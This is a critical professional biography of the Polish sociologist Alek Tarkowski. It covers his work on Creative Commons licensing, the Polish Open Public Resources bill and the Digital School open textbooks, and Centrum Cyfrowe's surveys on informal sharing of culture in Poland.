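# Alek Tarkowski: A Professional Biography

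## Training in sociology and work with Creative Commons

Alek Tarkowski (born 1977) is a Polish sociologist and digital policy strategist. He is Director of Strategy at Open Future, a European think tank for the digital commons, and has worked for about twenty years on the rules that decide who may copy, adapt and share things on the internet. These are his main posts:

- 2005: co-founder of Creative Commons Poland
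- 2008–2011: member of the Board of Strategic Advisors to the Prime Minister of Poland
- 2010–2020: co-founder and head of Centrum Cyfrowe, a think tank in Warsaw
- 2019–2024: member of the board of directors of Creative Commons, the American non-profit behind the licences of that name
- since 2020: co-founder, with Paul Keller, and Director of Strategy of Open Future
- since June 2025: board member of Wikimedia Europe, an association that works with the groups supporting Wikipedia

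Most of these dates come from *Alek Tarkowski*, the biography on the website of his employer, Open Future. It gives the wrong years for the Creative Commons board, as explained below.

### Education

Tarkowski's own account is almost the only source for his early years. He was twelve when communism fell in Poland and first saw the internet around 1996. In *About me*, he argues that the web was the formative event for Poles of his age, much more than the revolution of 1989. As a student at the turn of the century, he found his reading about the web online, a lot of it through the mailing list nettime-l, and thought it fresher than what his courses offered. His master's thesis covered N30, the protests of 30 November 1999 around the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle, and how the movement behind them used "new media" to coordinate and communicate.

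Tarkowski graduated from the University of Warsaw and took a doctorate in sociology at the Polish Academy of Sciences, according to his contributor profile, OECD's *Alek Tarkowski*. His field was the sociology of technology. His biographies don't give the dissertation's title or year. He was still writing it when he approached Creative Commons, but in April 2012 he signed a message to the organisation's European mailing list as "dr Alek Tarkowski" (Tarkowski, 2012), so he had finished by then. He also held a junior fellowship at the University of Toronto's McLuhan Program on Culture and Technology, which his biographies don't date.

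Tarkowski later wrote that setting up the Polish branch of Creative Commons turned out to be "a lot more important than the PhD". His career supports this. He has lectured at two Warsaw universities, according to Centrum Cyfrowe's *Alek Tarkowski*, but every post in the list above is in policy or advocacy.

### What a Creative Commons licence does

Copyright requires no registration, so a photographer who posts a picture automatically holds the exclusive right to copy and adapt it. Everyone else needs permission unless a legal exception covers them. A Creative Commons (CC) licence gives everyone that permission in advance, on stated conditions. The photographer keeps the copyright, and the licence would have no force without it.

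Tarkowski (2007) set out the four conditions of Creative Commons licences for Polish readers in *Otwarty model licencjonowania Creative Commons*, a paper for a librarians' conference in Toruń. A licence can require users to credit the author, limit them to non-commercial use, require them to release adaptations under the same licence, or forbid adaptations. Every licence includes the credit requirement, and the different combinations make six licences.

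Suppose a geography teacher finds a photograph of a river delta online and wants to crop it, label it in Polish, put it on a worksheet and post the worksheet for other schools to download.

Under full copyright, the teacher can probably show the picture in class, because many countries have an exception for teaching. Posting the labelled version for anyone to download usually falls outside that exception, so the teacher has to find the photographer and ask for permission.

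CC BY requires only credit, so the teacher can do all of it without asking permission, and could even sell the worksheet. The credit line must name the photographer, refer to the licence and note the changes.

Under CC BY with a share-alike condition (CC BY-SA), the teacher has the same freedoms, including sale, but must publish any adaptation under the same licence. The labelled photograph is an adaptation, so a colleague in another town can rework the labels. If the teacher prints the picture unaltered beside a separate text, the condition generally does not apply to the text. Share-alike prevents a publisher from improving the free photograph and then restricting reuse of the improved version, as plain CC BY allows.

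The share-alike idea came from free software, and Tarkowski named the GNU General Public License, a software licence with the same mechanism, as the direct inspiration for Creative Commons. He presented the project as a "third way" between mass copying that ignored the law and what Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, called a culture of control. Tarkowski thought such copying was common in Poland and often destructive to the existing ways of distributing culture.

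Two ideas from this period, openness and the digital commons, recur throughout his career. Openness is the principle that knowledge and culture should be legally and technically free to access and reuse. A digital commons is a digital resource, such as Wikipedia, that a community produces, shares and governs. The delta photograph under CC BY is open as soon as the photographer picks the licence, but it belongs to a commons in this stricter sense only if someone looks after the collection it is in. Early Creative Commons thinking mostly treated the two ideas as one. Tarkowski described its basic aim as enlarging the stock of common, freely available work by persuading authors to share. He also explained the commons as a way of managing resources that is neither a market nor a hierarchy, and he borrowed the legal scholar James Boyle's comparison between tightening copyright and the enclosure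 of common land in England.

### Creative Commons Poland

Tarkowski learned of Creative Commons in 2003 at the Oxford Internet Institute's first doctoral summer programme, which ran from 22 July to 9 August (Nash, 2003, *New scholarships for OII Doctoral Summer Programme*). There he met John Palfrey, who then ran Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society and told him about the licences. Several months later, Tarkowski and a friend, the sociologist Justyna Hofmokl, wrote to the Creative Commons headquarters offering to start a Polish chapter, and headquarters agreed.

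On 31 March 2005, Creative Commons publicly announced that work on Polish licences had begun (Creative Commons, 2005). Hofmokl and Tarkowski were in charge, and Elżbieta Traple, a law professor at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, was the legal lead. Sixteen jurisdictions already had their own versions of the licences, and about a dozen more were preparing them. The first hosts were the university's Institute of Civil Law and the Open Source Culture Foundation, a small non-profit that supported cultural periodicals.

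The two sociologists needed a law professor to port the Creative Commons licences, which means rewriting them to fit the law of a particular country. The original licences were based on American law, so if they had only been translated, Polish users would have had a text whose terms might not have matched anything in the Polish statute. By the end of 2007 there were 38 ported versions worldwide.

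Tarkowski considered the Polish rules on collecting societies, the bodies that gather royalties on authors' behalf, a more serious obstacle than public ignorance of the licences. The law presumed that these societies represented authors. It did not let authors waive certain kinds of payment, and it ruled out contract terms less favourable to the author than the statutory ones, even where the author wanted them. An author might therefore be unable to give a song away completely, even under a well-drafted licence. Fixing this required a change in the law, and Tarkowski's later work turned increasingly towards legal reform.

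In his 2007 paper, Tarkowski put the number of works under the Polish Creative Commons (CC) licence at about 100,000, compared with a conservative estimate of 80 to 100 million under all CC licences worldwide. The Polish share was therefore roughly 0.1 per cent, although the count excludes works that Poles released under the unported versions. Few Polish companies, publishers or institutions used the licences. After two years of promoting them, he reported that many creators and publishers did not know the rules of ordinary copyright, let alone the alternatives, and that some people who used a CC licence applied it incorrectly.

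By December 2007 the project had moved from Kraków to the University of Warsaw's centre for mathematical and computational modelling, with a commercial law firm, Grynhoff, Woźny and Maliński, as its second host. Creative Commons' *Poland*, a page from March 2008, lists Krzysztof Siewicz of that firm as the new legal lead. By the end of 2010 the host was Centrum Cyfrowe, which Tarkowski had just helped found.

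In December 2010, five years after the launch, the team submitted a plan for 2011 to headquarters on a Creative Commons wiki page also titled *Poland*. Three people worked on the project daily, in a country of 38 million. The team wrote that there was "no real community" involved from day to day, only partner organisations that it drew on for particular tasks.

Because the team was small, it turned to grant-givers. If a foundation makes an open licence a condition of its grants, every recipient has to use one, and nobody needs to persuade them one at a time. The team had already brought open licensing into the grants of the Orange Foundation, the charitable arm of the telecoms company, and into the foreign ministry's development aid programme. For 2011 it planned a toolkit for other funders. It also hoped that respectable funders would change the image of CC licences, which many Poles saw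 as something for "copyright fighters". It proposed to measure success by the number of funders that adopted the licences, the value of their programmes, the number of recipients and the amount of material released. These are sensible measures of spread, but they would not show whether anybody reused the material.

The team was frank about its weaknesses. Its leads had only partial funding for Creative Commons work, some of it from including CC licensing in other projects, and no project money. Because the team relied on volunteers and third parties, it could not plan against delays. It depended heavily on the individual leads and had no good answer to what would happen if one left. It also said it lacked time to work with affiliates abroad.

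The same plan included research on who in Poland used the licences and how, partly by crawling the Polish web. In 2012 Tarkowski asked on the mailing list whether people chose CC licences for "political" or "utilitarian" reasons. He said he knew of only anecdotal evidence and thought the question a perfect subject for a study ("the sociologist in me", he wrote). In that exchange a colleague had suggested that Creative Commons should oppose any activities that made its licences redundant. Tarkowski called the idea shocking, but added that the answer depended on why one promoted the licences. The 2010 plan had already given the Polish team's view that they were a legal tool for wider social, cultural and economic change, which is compatible with welcoming a law that makes them unnecessary.

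### Redesigning the global network

By the mid-2010s Tarkowski was also working for the parent organisation. *Alek Tarkowski*, a profile from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, describes him as European Policy Advisor to Creative Commons. When Creative Commons published *Announcing the official Polish translation of the CC 4.0 License* in November 2016, he was a policy advisor there and still public lead in Poland.

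That translation was part of a change that had called the whole network into question. Version 4.0 of the licences, released in November 2013, no longer needed porting, because one international text with official translations was enough. But porting was a large part of the reason Creative Commons had national affiliates. Creative Commons' *Community in 2025* (2025) recounts that without it, the network had to find other work, such as regional policy and raising awareness. In 2015 the organisation began a review, and Tarkowski co-chaired the committee with Ryan Merkley, the chief executive of Creative Commons.

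Under the old system, headquarters chose each affiliate, signed a memorandum of understanding with it and approved its work plan, according to Merkley in Creative Commons' *Flipping the Switch on a Revitalized CC Network*. Governance Across Borders' *Re-organizing Creative Commons* (2017), an outside commentary on the proposal, puts the number of affiliate organisations at about 100, often two to a country. A librarian could take part formally only through one of those institutions, and could lose the connection on changing jobs.

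Under the 2017 model, the librarian joins as an individual after two existing members vouch for the application. Members in one country form a chapter, which picks a public lead and sends a representative to a new Global Network Council. International work, such as on education or copyright reform, happens in "platforms" open to anyone. Organisations can join too, but only individuals vote. In *Network Strategy now complete*, Merkley and Tarkowski (2017) defended this voting rule because a person is accountable for their record of contributions, whereas an organisation's staff may change.

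The committee had commissioned an independent researcher, Anna Mazgal, to interview affiliate teams. Its consultation between January and March 2017 included 22 meetings, 55 conversations with individual affiliates and more than 230 written comments and edits. Some affiliates worried about losing control of fundraising and the right to speak for Creative Commons in their country. Others found the plan overcomplicated, or compared the council to the United Nations. Merkley and Tarkowski read the responses as an endorsement of the general direction and mostly clarified the text, though they dropped a proposed power to veto new members. They expected existing teams to form the core of the new ones. If a team was not interested, they assumed Creative Commons would stop working with it and make room for another.

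They had also assumed that the network would have several hundred members, and they were right about this. By January 2019 Creative Commons (2019) counted 306 individual members, 42 institutions and 31 chapters, and by 2025 the network had almost 1,000 members.

The governance went less well. About two years in, the council's executive committee, on which Tarkowski served around that time, asked members for feedback, and the Creative Commons Global Network published the answers anonymously. People with grievances are more likely to respond to such requests, but several of the complaints agree in detail. Applicants waited months for approval from a central body that did not know them. One chapter recruited a new leader from outside the community, could not get the person admitted in time and lost them. One member pointed out that government agencies and foundations wanted to deal with an institution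 rather than a loose group of individuals. A further comment listed, clause by clause, the parts of the strategy that did not exist: the secretariat, the committee on licences, the two funds, and any say for the council in headquarters' planning.

These are different kinds of failure. The new model introduced central admission to stop local groups from shutting out newcomers, so the delays count against the design, or at least against how the network ran it. The promised funds and committees were never delivered, and Creative Commons has since acknowledged that a tight budget kept it from supporting the network properly. In March 2025 it reported that the council had not met for over a year and that the network was in "a bit of governance limbo". The platforms had lasted best and were by then the most active part of the community.

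### The board seat

Tarkowski served on the board of Creative Commons from 2019 to 2024. Van Houweling (2019), in *Leadership Transitions at Creative Commons*, wrote as board chair on 13 August 2019 that Tarkowski had been appointed and had begun to serve. Creative Commons' register of past and present directors, *Board Members*, lists him for 2019–2024, and the organisation thanked him in *Welcoming New CC Board Members* (2025) for a five-year term that ended at the close of 2024. His Open Future biography dates his seat to 2021–2024, but the biography from his presidency of Centrum Cyfrowe, a post he left in 2020, already mentions it.

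In the same notice, the organisation credited him with helping to develop its strategy and leadership on its approach to "sharing in the age of AI". A farewell note is weak evidence of a director's influence, but the subject matches what he was working on at Open Future by then. He moved from the board to the Creative Commons Advisory Council.

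## Advising the Polish government on public resources and textbooks

While his team at Creative Commons Poland was persuading foundations to attach open licences to their grants, Tarkowski was also advising the Polish state, a much larger funder.

### The Board of Strategic Advisors

Tarkowski sat on the Board of Strategic Advisors to the Prime Minister, a group under Michał Boni that worked on long-term development strategy for Donald Tusk's government. A speaker biography from the conference organiser Personal Democracy lists his brief as the development of a digital society and his term as 2007–2011. His employer's biography gives 2008 as the start of the term.

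In June 2009 the board published *Poland 2030. Development Challenges*, with Boni as editor and Tarkowski among its 16 authors. According to the daily Rzeczpospolita, Boni presented the report to a forum in Krynica and said Poland could either continue without reforming, with 2–3 per cent growth and ever fewer people in work, or reform and keep growing at 4–5 per cent until 2030.

The official summary, *Podsumowanie raportu „Polska 2030. Wyzwania rozwojowe”*, lists ten challenges, none of them explicitly digital. The advisers treated digital policy as a means to other ends. They expected the big cities to pull ahead and wanted the state to spread the gains to poorer regions, partly through broadband. They were especially worried about the countryside. They also argued that connecting everyone once would not be enough. New technologies would keep arriving, so people needed a lasting ability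 to adopt them, and schools would have to provide most of it. The summary does not mention copyright or open licensing. Tarkowski also co-wrote the "Digital Poland" chapter of the government's long-term growth strategy.

From 2010 he also ran Centrum Cyfrowe, which campaigned for open licensing, so for about a year he both advised the government and led an organisation that lobbied it. He helped to conceive the Open Public Resources bill inside the prime minister's office and then commented on it from outside. He was open about both roles, but the overlap makes his influence hard to separate from that of his colleagues in government. Much of the favourable evidence about these policies also comes from people who helped to write them.

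Boni became head of the new Ministry of Administration and Digital Affairs in 2011, and Tarkowski advised the ministry on the bill. He also sat on its Council of Information. The biography that mentions this is undated, but he can't have joined before the ministry existed.

### The Open Public Resources bill

Polish law already gave people a right to public information, but it excluded most of what public schools, universities and cultural institutions made or paid for. On the board, Boni, Tarkowski and a third member, Igor Ostrowski, came up with a bill to cover these materials. Boni and Ostrowski took the idea to the new ministry when they became its minister and deputy minister. Tarkowski told the bill's history to the journalist Richard Poynder, who published the interview as *Developing a unified rule for openness* (Poynder, 2013).

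The ministry published the proposal in December 2012 as a set of "assumptions", which in Polish procedure describe a bill before anyone drafts its wording. It covered content of cultural, scientific or educational value that a public body had created or funded. Tarkowski's examples included journal articles, university textbooks, play scripts, films and public television programmes. The proposal probably would not have covered research data.

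Public bodies would have had to acquire the copyright in such works, or a share of it, and put the works online. They could choose how open to make them:

- Basic level: anyone can view the work, but gets no licence to reuse it.
- Intermediate level: a licence with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use.
- Full level: a free licence such as CC BY.

A body could also delay the release or opt out. The delay could last up to 12 months from publication, or 20 months from the day the author submitted the work, according to *Open access by law* (Targosz, 2013), a critique by an intellectual property specialist at the Jagiellonian University.

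Tarkowski considered these exceptions necessary but expected institutions to abuse them. He told Poynder that a general rule of openness would probably be too disruptive without them, but that they might keep the law from working at all. He also found the levels of openness confusing and predicted that officials would default to the least open one because it caused the least trouble. He wanted an agency to oversee the exceptions and teach institutions how to share.

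Centrum Cyfrowe submitted a detailed counter-proposal that would have scrapped the intermediate level and made the delays longer but finite. For example, if the national film institute paid 60 per cent of a film's cost, the producer would have a year or two to sell it in cinemas. Then anyone could watch it online for free, while the rights holder went on selling licences for television and translation. After at most seven years in total, the film would come under a free licence. For education and science, the whole delay would be six months. The think tank admitted that nobody had good data on how long publicly funded works go on earning money, and asked for research before the government fixed the periods.

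Artists' representatives saw the bill as the state taking artists' copyright. Many older artists had never had stable jobs or earned a public pension, and lived partly on royalties. Tarkowski complained that the critics ignored the levels and the opt-out. Centrum Cyfrowe replied to the charge of expropriation that the law would apply only to new works and that the grant was a payment for the rights. It also pointed out that most of the royalties gathered by collecting societies are inalienable under Polish law, which the bill would not have changed. Some artists feared that strangers would distort their work. Centrum Cyfrowe said that they could still sue, and that such abuse of freely licensed works was extremely rare.

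Centrum Cyfrowe could only partly reassure artists about royalties. It conceded that they were right to worry about fees for adaptations, because a free licence waives them. A playwright with a state grant, for example, could not have charged a company that wanted to turn the play into a musical. Tarkowski came to prefer a rule that let authors keep their copyright but required them to grant a free licence. This rule addressed the complaint about expropriation, but authors would still have lost the fees.

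A prominent commentator also suggested that Google would be the bill's main beneficiary. Tarkowski called the suggestion part of a smear campaign, and thought companies should have the same access as everyone else. But he granted that public resources could end up as free content for corporations. He wanted commercial users to give something back, but said free licences were poor tools for this because share-alike was the only such obligation they offered.

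Targosz's legal objections are harder to answer. Polish law forbids authors to assign copyright for kinds of use that do not exist yet, so a public body could not acquire all the rights to a work at the outset. The draft would have obliged authors to hand over the new rights later, without further pay. Centrum Cyfrowe thought this lawful but difficult in practice. Targosz also pointed out that a share in a copyright is of little use to a public body, because it can't release the work without the other owners' consent. Centrum Cyfrowe accepted shared ownership for projects that got less than half their funding from the state, and wanted the law to oblige both owners to open the work after a delay.

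One provision would have treated any work without a copyright mark as unprotected, so an author could have lost copyright because a public body forgot a label. Targosz thought this could not possibly become law, and wondered whether any trained lawyer had read the document before it went online. Tarkowski acknowledged to Poynder that the proposal was "clearly faulty" in some of its legal solutions, which made it harder for supporters to defend. The proposal also left the Copyright Act unchanged. This had seemed an advantage at first, because the culture ministry disliked copyright reform, but by 2013 Tarkowski believed that the bill could not work properly without such reform.

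More than 60 organisations commented before the consultation closed in February 2013. By May the digital ministry was talking about cultural heritage (mostly works already out of copyright) instead of culture. The bill never became law.

Poland later extended its rules on reuse to museums, libraries and archives, but it did so to implement a 2013 European directive. A draft from November 2014 covered cultural institutions' holdings only if they were out of copyright, and even then let the institutions restrict commercial use. The culture ministry, museums and collecting societies supported this narrow version, according to Communia, an association for the digital public domain on whose administrative council Tarkowski sat. Communia's opponents feared that companies would build catalogues and image banks to compete with the museums' own. Communia replied that such services were the purpose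 of the directive.

Parliament passed a separate act on reuse in 2016 and replaced it in 2021, as Monika Kawczyńska describes in her chapter of *E-administracja* (Dudzik, Kawka and Śliwa, 2024). The acts kept the idea of a general right to reuse public material, and the 2021 act also covers research data, but they did not keep the link between public funding and open licensing. Kawczyńska says the acts deal with information that public bodies hold, and mentions no duty on a film-maker or novelist to license a new work in return for a grant.

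### The Digital School textbooks

Open licensing was much more successful in schools. The government was commissioning new material for them, so it could set the terms in advance, and it needed only a decree.

The idea came from the movement for open educational resources (OER), teaching materials that anyone may use, adapt and redistribute under an open licence. Tarkowski co-founded the Polish Coalition for Open Education. *Poland Is Pioneering the World's First National Open Textbook Program*, published by the coalition's funder, Open Society Foundations, reports that it had grown to 34 organisations. Tarkowski drafted the government's Digital School programme with three other people from the coalition's member groups: Jarosław Lipszyc of the Modern Poland Foundation, and Alicja and Piotr Pacewicz of the Center for Civic Education. Witold Przeciechowski of the prime minister's office worked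 with them.

The education ministry accepted the draft, but the requirement for a free licence later disappeared. The coalition and the Modern Poland Foundation objected in the public consultation, and by the foundation's account the government restored the requirement at the last minute. The Council of Ministers approved the programme in April 2012.

The programme had four parts: teacher training, school equipment, devices for pupils, and electronic textbooks. The textbook budget was 45 million złoty (about €11 million) for 18 textbooks covering the core curriculum, licensed under CC BY. According to Centrum Cyfrowe, the contracts also required open file formats and accessibility for disabled users. Three universities and one commercial publisher, Grupa Edukacyjna, won the content contracts.

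Most other publishers boycotted the programme. In June 2012 they complained to José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission, with the support of the European and international publishers' federations. They argued that the ministry was breaking fair competition rules and creating a state monopoly, and that nobody would buy textbooks once free ones existed. They also threatened the universities with legal action. This account comes from Centrum Cyfrowe, which opposed the publishers and called the threats intimidation without a legal basis.

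Centrum Cyfrowe reported that the Commission "decisively backed" the e-textbooks, but the passage it quoted is weaker. In it, the Commission responded to a complaint about competition by writing that digital technologies inevitably challenge existing systems of formal teaching.

### Free textbooks that few teachers used

By the time the textbooks went online in late 2015, the government had started a second, much larger reform. From 2014 the education ministry printed its own free textbooks for the first three grades, and the state paid for commercial textbooks in higher grades, up to a price cap. The ministry projected that open textbooks would save parents €24 million in the first year and €168 million a year by 2020, according to Open Society Foundations.

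Tarkowski, Sitek and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Guide for implementation and evaluation of open e-textbook programs*, estimated that publishers and distributors lost 708 million złoty between 2014 and 2016, and that parents kept this money. They attributed the losses mainly to the subsidies, the price cap and the ministry's printed books. Publishers had correctly expected the state to shrink their market, but they had blamed the e-textbooks, which contributed little to the losses. The price cap hurt small firms most, because large publishers began to sell schools bundles covering every subject.

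The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the guide, which drew on an evaluation of the Polish programme. The guide's first author had helped to draft that programme, but the results were unfavourable to it. Of some 5.3 million teachers and pupils who could have used the e-textbooks, about 1 per cent were doing so. Production had cost about 48 million złoty, or roughly 900 złoty per actual user. If the government had made the books compulsory, the cost would have been 10.7 złoty per pupil. The second most successful commercial publisher spent a fifth as much for each percentage point of its market that it reached.

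An earlier brief, *Open textbooks in public education* (Tarkowski and Voicu, 2018), cites official statistics that 2 per cent of teachers used the books. The two figures cover different groups, and both are very low.

Tarkowski and Voicu blamed poor training, weak digital skills, and a lack of equipment and internet access in schools. In an evaluation, the Polish Ministry of National Education (2017) also found that teachers often saw no need to look for material beyond the commercial textbooks they already had. The state had been paying for those textbooks since 2014, so to teachers they were free too, and the e-textbooks had lost their main advantage a year before they came out. This seems to me at least as good an explanation as the lack of skills, and better training would not fix that problem.

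It is unknown whether the e-textbooks helped anyone learn. Tarkowski and colleagues describe the evaluation, which compared schools' exam results from 2014–2017 with a survey of the materials their teachers used, but they report no result. They explain that the comparison is difficult because better-equipped schools are more likely to use e-textbooks and may get better results anyway, and because the evaluation had data only for whole schools, not for classes or pupils.

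### Passive and active policies

Tarkowski had begun to doubt the strategy before these figures came out. In April 2016, a few months after the launch, he published *Active OER* (Tarkowski, 2016) on the Creative Commons website and asked whether the activists' work was done.

He distinguished strong openness from weak. Weak openness lets people read something for free, as with many scientific articles. Strong openness adds a licence to adapt it and a format that makes this practical. A geography teacher can give a class a textbook chapter on river deltas that is open in the weak sense, but strong openness also lets the teacher rewrite it for struggling readers and post the new version for other schools.

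The Polish government had chosen strong openness, and Tarkowski was glad of it. But he acknowledged that the licence had caused the fight with the publishers and that a weak policy would have avoided it. Most of the extra benefit of strong openness depends on people adapting the material, and he assumed that fewer than 5 per cent of users were willing to do so, though he said he had no data for this figure. A small number of adapters could still justify the licence if many other teachers used their versions, but he had no evidence of that either. He warned that without such evidence, governments might decide that strong openness was too much trouble.

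He proposed keeping the licence but no longer treating it as enough. He called a policy "passive" if it only put open material online and left its use to chance. An "active" policy would help people use the material, for instance by rewarding teachers who adapt and share it, building better repositories, or teaching digital skills. He wanted advocates to judge success mainly by how much people used the resources, rather than by how many existed. His own team's plan for 2011 had not included reuse as a measure of success.

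The ministry stopped providing its printed textbooks in 2017, partly because teachers had no choice between them, but open licensing continued. According to Tarkowski and Voicu, all educational content made in projects with European Social Fund money had to be openly licensed from 2015. In 2018 the government also announced something close to an active policy, a programme of about €12 million to train 15 per cent of public school teachers, who would create open materials and plan lessons around existing ones.

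## Leading Centrum Cyfrowe and studying how Poles share culture

Centrum Cyfrowe, the think tank that lobbied for the resources bill and the open textbooks, also did research. It began in 2010 as part of a foundation called Projekt: Polska and was still using the name Centrum Cyfrowe Projekt: Polska in January 2014, when it published *Kulturotwórcy*, a study of people who make culture happen locally. It later became a separate foundation. Tarkowski ran it for its first decade, as director and then as president.

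Justyna Hofmokl, with whom he had started Creative Commons Poland, was his deputy in the early years. Mirosław Filiciak, a media scholar at a Warsaw university, led the research. In an interview that the American media scholar Henry Jenkins published in two parts, Filiciak said the organisation aimed to increase cultural and civic engagement through digital technologies (Jenkins, 2012, *We Do Not Have Hollywood on the Outskirts of Warsaw*).

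Public grants, rather than technology companies or file-sharing sites, paid for much of the research. The National Centre for Culture, a state body, funded the think tank's best-known study, and the culture minister funded at least two later ones. The researchers worked for an organisation that was campaigning for looser copyright, which could have biased their work. They partly addressed this by publishing their raw data and questionnaires, whereas companies studying piracy in Poland usually kept theirs secret.

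### Circulations of Culture

The best-known study was *Obiegi kultury. Społeczna cyrkulacja treści* (Filiciak, Hofmokl and Tarkowski, 2012), published in English as *The Circulations of Culture*. It examined how Poles got books, music and films, and how many did so without paying.

They ran two surveys in 2011. In May, interviewers questioned 1,004 people in person, a sample representative of Poles over 15. In September and October, 1,283 people aged 16 to 50 filled in a longer questionnaire online. These respondents had to have an internet connection at home and use the internet and email at least a few times a week. The first survey shows how common a habit was nationwide, while the second describes only active internet users, about a quarter of Poles.

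The authors avoided the word "piracy" and wrote about "informal circulation", the sharing of books, music and films outside the market and public institutions, whether legal or not. They did so partly because Polish lawyers disagreed about whether downloading an unauthorised copy for private use broke the law, and no survey could establish the legal status of every file. They also thought that "piracy" focused attention on lost income rather than on what people gained by having more to read and watch. Hofmokl told Jenkins that the label left no room for debate, with "thieves" on one side and "evil corporations" on the other.

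The new term was not entirely neutral either. In communist Poland the "second circulation" was the underground press, and most Poles remember it with approval. The authors said they were playing on this association.

### The main figures

In the first survey, 13 per cent of Poles had bought a book, film or recording in the past year, and 33 per cent had obtained such works through informal digital circulation. The report also gives a figure of 39 per cent that includes people who borrowed physical copies. That figure is less reliable because the interviewers did not ask whether people had borrowed from friends or from a library, and the report's definition of informal circulation excludes libraries.

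According to the report, 62 per cent of Poles neither bought nor shared. This matches the 33 per cent figure and not the 39 per cent one, since 39 and 62 already add up to more than 100. If 62 per cent did neither, 38 per cent did at least one. Buyers and sharers add up to 46 per cent, so 8 per cent must have done both. The report confirms the breakdown:

- 62 per cent neither bought nor shared.
- 25 per cent only shared.
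- 8 per cent did both.
- 5 per cent only bought.

About 8 in 13 buyers therefore also shared informally, but only about a quarter of sharers bought anything.

The study's headline finding was that informal circulation reached about three times as many people as the market. That ratio depends heavily on the definition of "informal", which included all free streaming, even of music videos that record companies had put on YouTube themselves. Only 16 per cent of Poles downloaded files, close to the 13 per cent who bought something. Another 15 per cent streamed without downloading, and the rest of the 33 per cent counted as informal users had no internet access and received files on discs or memory sticks. The researchers considered their figures cautious, however, because some respondents may have hidden their downloading.

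Among the active internet users in the second survey, 72 per cent had downloaded files. About three quarters of this group gave price and the wider choice online as reasons for using informal sources. The study used a DVD of *Rise of the Planet of the Apes* as an example of the price problem. It cost 49.49 złoty in a Polish online shop, slightly less than in the United States. But American GDP per head was 3.8 times as high, so by the study's calculation the DVD was as expensive for a Pole as one priced at 188 złoty would be for an American.

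Half of the active users valued informal circulation mainly for broadening their horizons. Only 11 per cent called it theft and wanted stricter laws, while 8 per cent thought that everyone downloads anyway.

### Does sharing reduce sales?

The authors concluded that informal circulation was not replacing the market, mainly because people who downloaded files were the largest group of buyers. They made up 32 per cent of book buyers, 31 per cent of film buyers and 51 per cent of music buyers. The music figure is shaky because only about 40 people in the sample had bought any music, about 20 of them downloaders.

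The pattern is clearer for books. The report's figures imply that about 20 per cent of downloaders had bought a book, compared with 15 per cent of people who only streamed, 8 per cent of internet users who did neither and 6 per cent of people who were offline. So internet access alone does not explain why downloaders were more likely to have bought a book.

But none of this shows what downloaders would have bought if they had been unable to download. Young people both shared and bought more, and internet users were richer and better educated than other Poles. Even among people of the same age and income, those who love films will probably both download and buy more of them. People who share more can therefore also buy more, even if every download costs the industry money.

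The 13 per cent figure also counts people, not purchases. Suppose a music fan used to buy ten albums a year, and now buys two and downloads the other eight. The fan still belongs to the 8 per cent who do both, although record companies have lost eight sales.

The authors were inconsistent about how much they had proved. In one chapter they called the replacement theory false, but in the summary they wrote only that the study had not confirmed it, which is all the data support. In their conclusions they acknowledged that only long-term studies of the same people could show how the balance between buying and sharing would change under other conditions. They also believed that the people who only shared had never been customers, but Tarkowski told Jenkins that this was "strictly a hypothesis".

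Tarkowski asked for outside comments on the report, and the English edition included one of them, *"Circulations of culture" in Poland and everyland*. The commentator admired the study but wrote that such descriptions offer at best "indications, but not proof" of whether sharing replaces buying, and thought that question less interesting than what people do with culture.

People from the creative industries were more hostile and publicly accused the researchers of legitimising theft. Filiciak replied, in the second part of the interview with Jenkins, that policymakers had to weigh wider access to culture against the legal problem, and that many sharers might pay if they had a decent legal offer. He added that many of the critics agreed with the researchers in private, but his statement is the only evidence for this.

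Later research has given less support to the Polish report's conclusion. In *Incentivising 'pirates' to pay*, a 2022 paper from the University of Warsaw, Hardy and Rożynek wrote that studies had repeatedly shown that internet piracy displaces authorised consumption. They surveyed comic-book readers in three waves and gave some of them free digital comics from a legal provider to see whether their habits changed. The Polish report had called for this kind of research, which follows the same people over time.

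Centrum Cyfrowe repeated part of its survey in November 2012, with a new sample of 1,000 people, and published the results as *"Obiegi kultury" rok później* (2013). The share of buyers was still 13 per cent, while the published figure for informal digital circulation rose from 33 to 37 per cent. The think tank called this a rise of five percentage points. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, which matters because a rise of about four points could be chance with samples of this size.

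The share of people who obtained no books, music or films had fallen by five percentage points, while the share of buyers had stayed at 13 per cent. The team therefore hypothesised that the new sharers had not been customers before, so their sharing caused no losses. But the two surveys covered different people, so some buyers could have switched to sharing while others started to buy, leaving the total unchanged. The repeat survey also did not show whether buyers were buying less than before.

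### The ACTA protests

The report came out in January 2012, during the largest protests about internet policy Poland had seen. Protesters opposed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), an international treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights that covered fake goods and online copying. Governments had negotiated it largely in secret.

Tarkowski had close colleagues on both sides of the ACTA debate. Michał Boni, now the minister for digital affairs, had led the prime minister's strategic advisers when Tarkowski was one of them. On 23 January Boni defended the treaty and said it would not change Polish law or the rights of internet users, as Gera (2012) reported in *Poland defends stance on treaty after web attacks*. Jarosław Lipszyc, who had drafted the Digital School programme with Tarkowski, argued that ACTA could do harm even without changing the law, because it would encourage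 officials and companies to enforce existing rules more harshly.

At least 70,000 people demonstrated against ACTA in Poland, and some estimates put the number at 100,000 (Jurczyszyn, Kołtan and colleagues, *Obywatele ACTA*, 2014). The protests peaked on 25 January, and Poland signed the treaty the next day. On 3 February the prime minister, Donald Tusk, suspended ratification and conceded there had not been enough consultation (*Poland freezes anti-piracy pact ratification*, 2012). The European Parliament rejected ACTA on 4 July.

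Tarkowski's documented part in this was small and came through his organisation. On 10 February, a week after Tusk had backed down, Centrum Cyfrowe (2012) joined Lipszyc's Modern Poland Foundation, the privacy group Panoptykon and others in a statement offering to help with public debate and proper consultations on ACTA. *Circulations of Culture* was not a response to the protests, since its surveys had finished by early October 2011. Filiciak called the timing incidental. The timing brought the report a much larger audience, and the report gave people who objected to the word "piracy" figures to cite.

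### From file sharing to social norms

The surveys had covered people who obtained files, and the team next studied those who supplied them. *Tajni kulturalni* (Filiciak, Danielewicz and colleagues, 2012) drew on interviews with people who subtitled foreign films, kept large collections on file-sharing sites or ran free game servers. Tarkowski contributed a commentary. The legal position was clearer this time, and the researchers stated that most interviewees were breaking copyright law and usually knew the risk. They wanted to understand why people did this work unpaid, and compared them, with some reservations, to cultural institutions. Some interviewees reached tens of thousands of people and could decide what was available in Polish.

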